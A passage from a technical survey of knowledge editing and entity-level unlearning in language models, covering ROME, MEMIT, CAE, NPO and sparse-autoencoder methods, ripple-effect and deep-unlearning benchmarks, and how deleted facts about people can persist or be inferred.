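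Each ROME edit changes one fact in one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle", changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" requires a separate edit, because that sentence starts from a different name and so uses a different key. Many facts in K(e) have the entity as their object, and edits under the entity's own name may leave all of them unchanged.

### How far an edit spreads to other names

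Applying the edited matrix to any other key k' shows what happens to another name:

Ŵk' − Wk' = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k') / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the change intended for the edited name. The fraction after it is a single number, so every other name gets the same change, scaled by its overlap with the edited key.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k' = (0.6, 0.8). The numerator is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so the other name receives 60% of the intended change. It would receive none of the change if its key were (0, 1) and all of it if its key were (1, 0).

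If k' belongs to an alias, which the edit should reach, 60% may be too little to change the answer, but if it belongs to a namesake, 60% may be enough to corrupt a fact about somebody else. The formula does not depend on whether the two names refer to the same entity. The percentage also describes only the output of one MLP block, and later layers may amplify or cancel the change.

C can make an edit to one key affect a second key more than an edit to the second affects the first. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction heavily, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Editing (1, 0) still passes 60% of the change to (0.6, 0.8). Editing (0.6, 0.8) passes only about 10% to (1, 0), because the two keys overlap in the direction that the edit avoids. So even if a test shows that editing one person spares a second, editing the second may still change the first.

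Two people with exactly the same name are the hardest case. Attention uses only earlier words, so words after the name cannot affect its key. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" and "Dick Hanley, the football coach" have identical keys if nothing comes before the name, and a ROME edit to one man would also apply to the other. Only earlier words, as in "the swimmer Dick Hanley", can give them different keys.

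An editor could try to protect a namesake by requiring that its key receive no change. In the example with C as the identity, this means replacing the row (1, 0) in the correction with (1, −0.75), which applies the full change to k\* and none to k'. But the key (0, 1), which belongs to another name and was unaffected by the original edit, now receives 75% of the change in the opposite direction. If two names have identical keys, no correction can change the output for one without changing it for the other.

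Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used 120 edits about well-known entities to measure how often real edits still apply when the entity is called by an alias. The table also shows how often other facts about the entity survived the edit.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Same subject under an alias | Subject's other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 99% | 73% | 53% |
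| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 98% | 79% | 41% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 38% |

ROME failed about a quarter of the alias tests even in the better model. It edited Llama-2-7B at layer 5, but Sakata and colleagues found that this model's grouping of an entity's names keeps improving until about layer 8. The aliases may therefore have had only partly similar keys at layer 5.

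The low figures for the subject's other facts also fit the formula. A question about a person's employer has the same key as a question about the person's birthplace, so it receives 100% of the change meant for the birthplace. This is a serious side effect for someone like Schrems, who wants one date corrected. It may help with a full removal, but the editor does not control how the other facts change.

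### MEMIT: many facts in one update

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, but ROME must store the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between preserving old values and storing new ones.

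Let K₁ hold the new keys and M₁ the values they should produce. MEMIT looks for a correction Δ that minimises the total squared error over the old and new keys. The condition for a minimum is

(W + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

where C₀ is KKᵀ, as before. Since WC₀ = VKᵀ, those terms cancel and leave

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

R holds the change that each new fact needs. In practice, C₀ is an average over sampled text multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, and a higher weight preserves old knowledge more strongly. With a single new fact, the change to another name, as a fraction of the change to the edited name, still equals ROME's overlap fraction.

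MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first calculates how the hidden state at layer 8 would have to change. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the activations after editing each layer, because every edit affects the layers above it.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the right answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied to the same facts one at a time. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed with MEMIT, falling from 27.0% to 26.6%.

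### Why edits to the same subject conflict

A hundred facts about one person are harder for MEMIT than 10,000 facts about different subjects. Suppose two facts share the key k and need the changes r₁ and r₂. Putting both into MEMIT's formula shows that k receives

(r₁ + r₂) × a / (1 + 2a), where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When a is large, this is close to the average of r₁ and r₂. With n facts it approaches the average of all n changes, so each fact contributes only 1/n of the change it needs. Editing the facts one after another with ROME has a different problem, because the last edit sets the layer's output to its own v\*, and the search for that v\* doesn't require preserving the earlier edits.

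*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) used 100 invented facts to measure how sharing a subject affects MEMIT's edits. In one version of the test, every fact was about "John Smith", while in the other, each had a different subject but the relations and answers were the same. MEMIT's success rate in Llama-3-8B was 99% with different subjects and 38% with John Smith. The rate dropped sharply with as few as two facts about one subject, and fell below 50% at ten.

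The problem had mostly gone unseen in benchmarks, because CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They tested six editing methods on three models of up to seven billion weights. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when the facts shared a subject. The first edit in a sequence also survived less well if the last one was about the same subject. The keys of two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, as the explanation predicts. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) concludes more generally that edits avoid interfering with other knowledge only if the representations are at right angles.

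The conflict comes from calculating a separate value for each fact. One vector can carry many facts, as the hidden state at a name normally does, so Dong and colleagues searched for a single value that would make all the new answers about a subject probable. In batches where MEMIT's success had fallen to about 50%, this merged version stayed above 90%. With all 100 facts, it raised the success rate in Llama-3-8B from 38% to 71%, but reached only 44% on rewordings. One vector may be too small to hold 100 arbitrary new answers.

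Fine-tuning one layer showed little sign of the conflict, with success rates of 67% for the same subject and 73% for different subjects. But it did far more damage, preserving only about a quarter of unrelated facts in both cases.

### Consistency-Aware Editing

Removing an entity should be easier than rewriting it, because every fact can have the same new answer, "Unknown". But when Han and colleagues calculated the change for each prompt separately, as MEMIT does, the edited states were widely scattered. Averaging changes that point in different directions weakens them. Two changes of length 1 average to a length of 0.71 if they are at right angles, and to zero if they are opposite.

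Their method, Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE), pulls the edited states towards each other in five steps:

1. Collect facts. CAE takes the entity's facts from Wikidata and turns each triple into a prompt with a template.
2. Add paraphrases. A language model rewrites the prompts, so that the name appears in more varied contexts.
3. Select keys. CAE records the key at the name's last token for every prompt. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which these keys vary. CAE scores each key by how much of it lies along those directions, and keeps the highest-scoring keys until they account for a set share of the total, such as 95%.
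4. Calculate the changes. For each remaining prompt j, CAE looks for a change δⱼ to the hidden state hⱼ that makes "Unknown" probable and also keeps the edited state close to the earlier ones.
5. Update the weights. MEMIT's formula converts the changes into new weights, spread over several layers.

The fourth step minimises

−log P("Unknown" | prompt j, hⱼ + δⱼ) + 0.05 × ‖(hⱼ + δⱼ) − average of the earlier edited states‖²

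The first term is small when the model is likely to answer "Unknown", and the second is the penalty that aligns the edits. The first prompt has no earlier states to match, so it could in principle set the direction for all the others, but four random orders of the prompts gave similar results.

About 70 prompts were enough for one person. Prompts written by ChatGPT also worked, so the method does not depend on Wikidata. But Han and colleagues tested this on famous people, about whom ChatGPT has learned a lot. For a private individual, ChatGPT's prompts could miss some facts, and the method might then fail to remove them.

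There is limited evidence that the penalty causes the improvement. Varying its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 made little difference, which shows that the method is stable across that range but doesn't show how it would perform without the penalty. AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts the update to directions unused by existing knowledge, also produced tightly grouped states but removed much less.

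### Results on real people

Han and colleagues used two benchmarks for removing whole entities. *RWKU* (2024), short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, covers 200 famous people. It has 13,131 forget probes, which test what a model still recalls about them, and 11,379 probes of neighbour facts. More than half of the forget probes are adversarial, meaning they use unusual methods, such as role play or another language, to draw out the fact. The rest are ordinary questions and sentences with a gap to fill. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) explains that the scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

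TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented authors, so researchers know exactly what the model should forget. Li and colleagues credit it with introducing entity-level unlearning.

The table shows the RWKU results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people, with a separately edited model for each person. The last column gives the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

| Method | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) | General quiz |
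|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 52.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 |

CAE removed more than any other editing method, but it also did the most damage to neighbour facts. It lowered the forget score by 63.7 points and the neighbour score by 18.5, or about 3.4 points of forgetting for each neighbour point lost. The ratio was 3.7 for MEMIT and 4.7 for EMMET, which applies ROME's exact condition to many facts at once. CAE therefore forgot more but was no more selective than these two methods. Its clearest advantage is over NPO, which damaged neighbour facts about as much, forgot less, and lost 12 points on the general quiz.

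AlphaEdit's result suggests a reason for the trade-off. If the entity's keys lie mostly in directions shared with other knowledge, restricting the edit to unused directions protects the neighbours but removes most of the edit.

The lowest forget score came from in-context unlearning, which changes only the prompt and none of the model's weights. The probes also count an answer as forgetting whether it says the information could not be found or invents a replacement. When Han and colleagues asked about a nickname Jackie Chan acquired in Australia, the model edited with CAE replied that it could not find the information, while the one edited with MEMIT answered "The Smiling Assassin". For someone in Holmen's position, an invented answer could be worse than the original fact.

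CAE looks weaker in a smaller comparison on ten people. Its forget score was 12.9 (lower means more forgetting), but its neighbour score fell from 87.6 to 53.5. A version of NPO trained to resist adversarial prompts forgot nearly as much, with a forget score of 15.5, and had a higher neighbour score of 63.4. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised the forget score to 19.5 and the neighbour score to 69.5.

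Han and colleagues also removed five people from one model, one after another. The earlier removals held, which they take as a sign of robustness, but the model also lost facts about people not yet removed. Recall about Jackie Chan fell from 0.79 to 0.57 after Bruce Lee's removal. After Chan's removal, recall about the next person on the list, identified only as Warren, fell from 0.76 to 0.26. A company that handled thousands of requests this way could erase many facts about people who had not asked to be removed.

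### Questions that omit the name

Han and colleagues found that CAE did relatively badly on difficult questions that avoid the person's name. On Llama 3, the score fell from 0.718 to 0.092 for simple questions, but only from 0.880 to 0.296 for reverse questions, which describe the person and ask for the name. For questions that replace the name with an equivalent expression, the score fell to 0.068 on Llama 3 but only to 0.234 on Llama 3.1, so this weakness varies between models.

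The overlap formula may explain this. CAE changes what the network does with keys produced by the person's name. "Who starred in *Rush Hour*?" produces the film's key instead, and the edit affects that key only to the extent that it overlaps with Jackie Chan's. ROME needed a second edit for the Space Needle for the same reason. Adding prompts that start from the film would extend the edit to the film's key, but might also damage what the model has learned about the film and its other actors.

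The method also worked less well on questions in other languages. On Llama 3, their score only halved, from 0.456 to 0.230, perhaps because the name in another script has a different key.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and Opt-Out

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make a text more probable. Gradient-based unlearning uses gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the adjustment to make the text less probable. It requires access to the weights and a set of texts or question–answer pairs about the entity, but no theory about keys or layers. It also requires a rule for when to stop, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and training that continues after the model has stopped giving the answer keeps damaging the weights.

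NPO (negative preference optimisation) slows down by itself. It compares the current probability of a listed text, p, with its probability in the original model, p₀, and multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ)

where β controls how soon the training fades. At the start p equals p₀, so the factor is 1. With β set to 1, it falls to 0.2 once the text is a ninth as probable as before. NPO therefore needs the original model as a reference, in addition to the list.

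Both methods also lower the probability of words unrelated to the entity. Gradient ascent on the sentence "Stephen King was born in Portland", for example, makes "was born in" less likely as well as "Portland". *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why simple methods often impair a model's general ability.

*Opt-Out* (2024) applies optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, to entity-level unlearning. It uses a transport distance to limit how far the weights move from their original values. Like NPO, it needs the original model and text about the entity. The limit protects against damage but does not add missing facts to the list.

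Training that can change every weight could in principle alter all the routes to a fact, including attention heads that ROME and MEMIT do not change. On RWKU, however, it did not produce wider coverage. Gradient ascent scored 46.7 on the adversarial probes and NPO scored 24.8, compared with 22.0 for CAE (lower is better). The training-based methods also needed at least 300 examples per person and two 80 GB GPUs, while the editing methods ran on one 40 GB GPU.

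Training looks better on TOFU. On 20 invented authors, gradient ascent cut the average probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.0009, and NPO, combined with further training on facts to keep, cut it to 0.034. CAE left it at 0.155. But CAE barely changed the overall score for retained abilities (from 0.635 to 0.629), while gradient ascent reduced it to 0.569. Gradient methods may do better on TOFU because the list matches the text from which the model learned the facts, a match nobody could arrange for a real person.

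*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain, 2025) compared ROME and two other editing methods with standard unlearning on TOFU. Editing removed more in some settings, but it shared the main weakness of standard unlearning. It could not remove everything the model was supposed to forget without harming overall performance.

### Making a familiar name unfamiliar

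Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train the model to respond to the entity's name as it does to unknown names, without using a list of facts about the entity. They use the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

They keep every feature with a separation score above 0.4 in either direction, using names such as those in TOFU as the unknown ones. Then they enter only the target's name and adjust the model's weights to reduce

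sum over "known" features of max(zⱼ + 1, 0) + sum over "unknown" features of max(1 − zⱼ, 0)

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j at the last token of the name, before the sparse autoencoder sets weak features to zero. A "known" feature with a strength of 3 adds 4 to the total, and adds nothing once its strength has fallen to −1. The total cannot drop below zero, so training has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent. Working on all the layers at once made training unstable, so each step uses one layer chosen at random.

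Yamashita and colleagues compared the methods on 100 people from RWKU. To limit damage, they checked each model every ten rounds of training and used the last version before its neighbour score fell by more than 10%. The comparison included RMU, which pushes the hidden state in a random direction. The table gives the best version of each method.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: forget | Llama 3.1 8B: neighbour | Gemma 2 9B: forget | Gemma 2 9B: neighbour |
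|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.1 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| NPO | 69.3 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 83.2 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 83.8 | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder-guided | 46.8 | 83.5 | 57.1 | 82.2 |

The sparse-autoencoder method caused the most forgetting in both models and lowered the neighbour score by less than two points. But even in the best result, the Llama model still answered nearly half of the probes. CAE had much lower forget scores but did much more damage, although the two studies scored answers differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

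Yamashita and colleagues also measured the share of related tokens at the person's name, as Geva and colleagues had done for Joe Montana. They did this in models that they had trained until the forget score reached zero, or for as long as the experiment allowed. Gradient ascent left the share almost unchanged, even though the model had stopped giving the answers. The sparse-autoencoder method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) likewise warns that suppressing an answer can leave a trace of the subject inside the model.

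The method needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the particular model, so it is limited to open models that have one. It also depends heavily on the name. In Llama, the forget score was 37.9 for direct questions and 56.3 for adversarial ones. The training input is the name alone, which doesn't distinguish between people who share it, so a namesake would probably become unfamiliar to the model too. All the targets were people, and the features were found using people's names, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a company.

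## Facts that should change with an edit and facts that should not

Facts about a person depend on other facts. If an editor gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model's answers about the brother's family should change too, but its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. An edit's *ripple effect* is the set of other facts that should change, or wrongly do change, as a result. Removing a fact raises a similar problem, because someone may be able to work it out from the facts that remain.

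### One edit, six tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model has to add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. The edit's *severity* is the number of triples in that set. Changing Rome's country to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in the city. Adding a sibling usually affects fewer facts.

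The RippleEdits benchmark tests facts within two steps of the edit. In the main example, the edit gives Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince's real sister is Tyka Nelson.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The list now includes Carminowe's profession |
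| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The list now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | The list now includes Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

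Compositionality I adds a step after the edited fact, going from Prince to his new brother and then to a fact about that brother. Compositionality II adds a step before it, going from the record label to Prince and then to his new brother.

Cohen and colleagues built 5,000 edits from facts recently added to Wikidata, random facts, and facts about entities whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. For the last two groups, they replaced the true object with a false one of the same type. One edit, for example, changed Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. They tested three editing methods on five models.

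The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned entities caused more logical errors. The best results came from putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, although this also left many errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models did worst on the two kinds of composition, and that scores on another benchmark fell as questions required more steps.

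### What recent scores mean for coverage

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, repeated the test with 100 separate edits about popular entities. Their method, also called SUIT, builds on AlphaEdit and limits each edit to the parts of the key and hidden state that matter most for the fact. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Criterion | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
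| Compositionality I | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Preservation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Relation specificity | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

AlphaEdit's edits carried over to every alias tested but to only about a fifth of the logical consequences, so a complete alias list would not have fixed its main weakness. If someone asked for a fact about their former marriage to be corrected, the model might give the right answer when asked about them but the old answer when asked about their former spouse, which would be a missed match.

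The zero for Compositionality II means that the model never gave the edited answer when a question identified the person by description. An editor cannot fix this by listing every possible description. But three different methods all scored exactly zero, which is a reason for caution, since the 100 edits may have come with few questions of this kind.

The Compositionality I score matters mainly for corrections. A model might learn a person's new employer but still give the old employer's city as the place where the person works. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered about half of such questions correctly.

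Relation specificity measures whether an edit damages the model's other knowledge about the entity. AlphaEdit scored 0.597, so the model got about 40% of these other facts wrong after the edit, although it may have had some of them wrong before. MEMIT scored low because its edits missed most aliases and also changed facts that should have stayed the same.

MEMIT's aliasing score varies greatly between studies. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same group of popular entities and measured 75.7% for MEMIT in Llama-3-8B. Cao and colleagues also measured widely different scores in two models. By contrast, logical generalisation scores were almost identical in the two RippleEdits studies, at 18.6% and 18.8%, so poor logical generalisation seems to depend much less on the set-up.

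The criteria suit a correction like the one Schrems wanted. For a full removal, preservation and relation specificity should be scored in reverse, because the identities of Prince's sister and mother are part of K(Prince), and a model that still names them as his relatives has failed. The facts to preserve are those about other entities, such as Tyka Nelson's profession.

### Editing the consequences too

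ChainEdit tries to improve logical generalisation by also editing the facts that follow from an edit. Dong and colleagues mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata and kept those that a language model classified as generally true, with some selection by hand. Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and makes Mary the mother of Alice in the same batch of edits.

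With MEMIT, adding facts to the edit raised logical generalisation in Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate for the edited facts themselves fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because many of the added facts shared a subject. MEMIT-Merge, which calculates one value for all the facts about a subject, avoided most of that loss.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the linking facts needed to draw the conclusion. When they kept only questions for which Llama-3-8B had these facts, logical generalisation with MEMIT-Merge alone was still 19.5%. It rose to 33.1% when they put the linking facts in the prompt, and to 71.0% when they used ChainEdit on the filtered questions. The model therefore had much of the necessary information but did not combine it with the edited fact.

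Rules of this kind can also add errors. A father's spouse may be a stepmother, so if someone asks for one correction, the model could end up naming the wrong person as their mother. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they keep rules that hold in most cases, even if some have exceptions.

Some edits have more than one valid consequence. Suppose an edit makes Carminowe the brother of Prince, and siblings must share a father. The model could then assign Prince's father to Carminowe or Carminowe's father to Prince. Either result is consistent, but both cannot be true. ChainEdit can list both and let a user choose. RippleEdits tests whether Prince's mother stays the same, so a model that assigned Carminowe's parents to Prince would lose marks for a logically possible answer.

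### Why some facts change together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the gradients of facts. A fact's gradient g is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises its log-probability fastest. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts:

GradSim(a, b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ × ‖g_b‖)

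A small training step of size η along gₐ changes the log-probability of fact b by about η × (gₐ · g_b). In a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a GradSim of 24/25, or 0.96, so training on one fact changes the other almost as much. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a GradSim of zero, so a small step for one fact leaves the other unchanged.

Across several models and editing methods, related facts with a higher GradSim were more likely to change correctly along with the edited fact. GradSim was low in failures involving negated statements, edits that spread too far, and questions in another language. Qin and colleagues call this a correlation and do not establish a cause. The argument about small steps applies most directly to ordinary training, whereas ROME and MEMIT calculate their updates with a formula.

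*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations. These correlations may not match the connections a person would expect, so an editor who checks only obviously related facts may miss some of the damage.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J and, for each edit, checked one set of facts that should change and another that should not. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should change did, but the model's answers went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the facts that should not. The first figure is much higher than the logical generalisation scores above, probably because the studies count different related facts.

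Methods that made more of the wanted changes did not always disturb more of the facts that should stay. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, made 68.2% of the wanted changes and disturbed 54.5% of those facts, while AlphaEdit made 66.8% and disturbed 71.2%.

Huang and colleagues then compared edits by how close the keys of the related facts were. Damage was more common when the key of a fact to be kept was close to the edited key, as the overlap formula for ROME would predict. Wanted changes were most common when the keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers, edits could succeed less often, much as they do when MEMIT edits several facts about John Smith. These patterns are also correlations. Huang and colleagues use them in a method that plans the changes to all related facts together and skips an edit if the plan looks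 too risky.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model often learns a fact in only one direction, as Ghosh and colleagues found with marriages in GPT-4.1. "Prince founded Paisley Park Records" and "Paisley Park Records was founded by Prince" express the same fact, but they train the model to continue from different names. If a model has learned both directions separately, an edit that stops it from recalling the fact when given Prince's name may not stop it from doing so when given the label's name.

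In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested unlearning with reversed questions. They took Wikidata facts that two models could already recall, used only direct questions to train the models to forget them, and then asked about the same facts in other ways. The score is 1 minus the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one, so a higher score means more forgetting. Their own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training to preserve related facts.

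| Model and method | Direct question | Reversed question | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 |

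Reversed questions had the lowest score after each of these unlearning runs. Gradient ascent removed almost all the direct answers from Mistral-7B, but the model answered the reversed questions slightly better than before.

The results are consistent with models storing the two directions separately, but they don't prove it. Unlearning might instead affect only questions that resemble the training questions. The paraphrase results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because NPO scored 0.595 on paraphrases in Llama-3-8B, close to its 0.635 on direct questions. The change carried over to new wordings but much less to the reversed fact. A forget set should therefore include questions that start from the other entity, even when they seem to repeat facts already on the list.

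### Inferring a deleted fact

Even if a model has lost a fact in both directions, the remaining facts may imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Deleting this fact achieves little if the model still answers that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Their rule for combining the two is

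(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

A rule like this doesn't hold for every real family, but it makes the problem precise. Let K be all the facts the model holds, R the set of rules, and U the facts that a method removes. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains everything in K and everything that the rules can derive from it. *Deep unlearning* of a fact k requires that

k is not in Ω(K without U, R)

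Superficial unlearning removes k itself but leaves facts that imply it.

With only these three facts, an editor has to remove the target fact and either the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father. Suppose the model also holds two reversed facts, that Wyatt's mother is Camila and that Xavier's wife is Camila. Two more rules then apply. A person's mother has that person as a child, and a man's wife has him as a husband.

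Wyatt's mother now has to go, because that fact alone implies the target. The editor also has to break the connection through Xavier, which leaves two options:

- Remove Camila's child, Wyatt's mother and Wyatt's father, which is three facts.
- Remove Camila's child, Wyatt's mother, Camila's husband and Xavier's wife, which is four facts.

Removing only one side of the marriage would not work, because the rules would restore it from the other side. Both sets are *minimal*, since putting back any one fact makes the target deducible again, but the smallest such set has three facts.

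Wu and colleagues score a method by how much of a minimal set it removed:

recall = the highest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*| over all minimal sets U\*

The bars count the facts in a set, and U ∩ U\* contains the facts that belong to both. A method that removed only Camila's child and Wyatt's mother would remove two of the three facts in the smaller set, for a recall of 0.67. Anyone could still deduce the target from Wyatt's father and the marriage. Recall therefore measures progress, and only a recall of 1 means the method has broken every connection. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the chosen minimal set that the model keeps.

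Finding the best minimal set can take too long in large collections, so Wu and colleagues generate many sets at random and use the one with the highest recall. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

The dataset, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for inferring some facts from others. Wu and colleagues used invented families because real databases have too many gaps. They tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models of up to eight billion weights. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage. When they also had to remove the facts that implied it, they either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Results were better in the larger models.

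Removing a whole entity is simpler in one respect, because a rule of this kind can only produce facts about people who appear in the facts it starts from. Removing every triple with Camila as subject or object would therefore also be a deep removal, since the rules could not produce a new fact about her from the triples that remain.

That guarantee depends on finding every triple. If a search misses only the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, the rules restore the deleted facts that Camila's husband is Xavier and, since Xavier is Wyatt's father, that her child is Wyatt. Overlooking an alias could have the same effect.

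### Inference from real facts

People also draw conclusions from hints that prove nothing on their own. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced fixed rules with a judge. They selected 200 facts each from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied five unlearning methods to them. To find supporting facts, they searched YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million triples, for connections of up to three steps between the subject and object of each deleted fact.

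They asked the unlearned model to answer yes, no or unknown for each possible supporting fact. A fact counted if the model answered yes and the entropy of its three probabilities was at most 1 bit, the value when it is evenly split between two answers. The language model o4-mini then read the supporting facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the target. Their effectiveness score is

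(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before

For example, a drop from 5 to 2 gives 0.6. In most of the tests, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge's assessment included supporting facts than when it covered only the target. In more than half, it was over 30% lower.

In one case, the model became uncertain that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, and the entropy of its answer rose from 0.252 to 1.127. But the model retained the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two claims.

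The inference is plausible, but an architect known for working with a company did not necessarily design every building it owns. The judge also saw the target before assessing the evidence, whereas a user looking for an unknown fact would have to think of it first. Wei and colleagues found that the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 cases, so people do reach similar ratings when they have the same information.

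The tests also showed that results can depend heavily on the model. One version of NPO scored 0.585 for effectiveness in Llama-3-8B while leaving 93.6% of the answers about nearby facts unchanged. The same version scored only 0.004 for effectiveness in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Questions that pass through the deleted fact

A multi-step question can also show that a model still uses a fact it no longer states. For example, a model might fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent of his country. That answer depends on the deleted fact itself, so the model may never have lost it, whereas in the Flores family other facts imply the deleted one. The two problems need different remedies, because removing supporting facts does not help if the model still has the deleted fact.

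Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six forms of reasoning that might reach a deleted fact. A question can follow a chain of facts, apply a general rule to a particular case, or use another name for the same entity. It can also ask what several things have in common, rule out alternatives until one remains, or reason backwards from a consequence that is false. Qian and colleagues built such questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They measured

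forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

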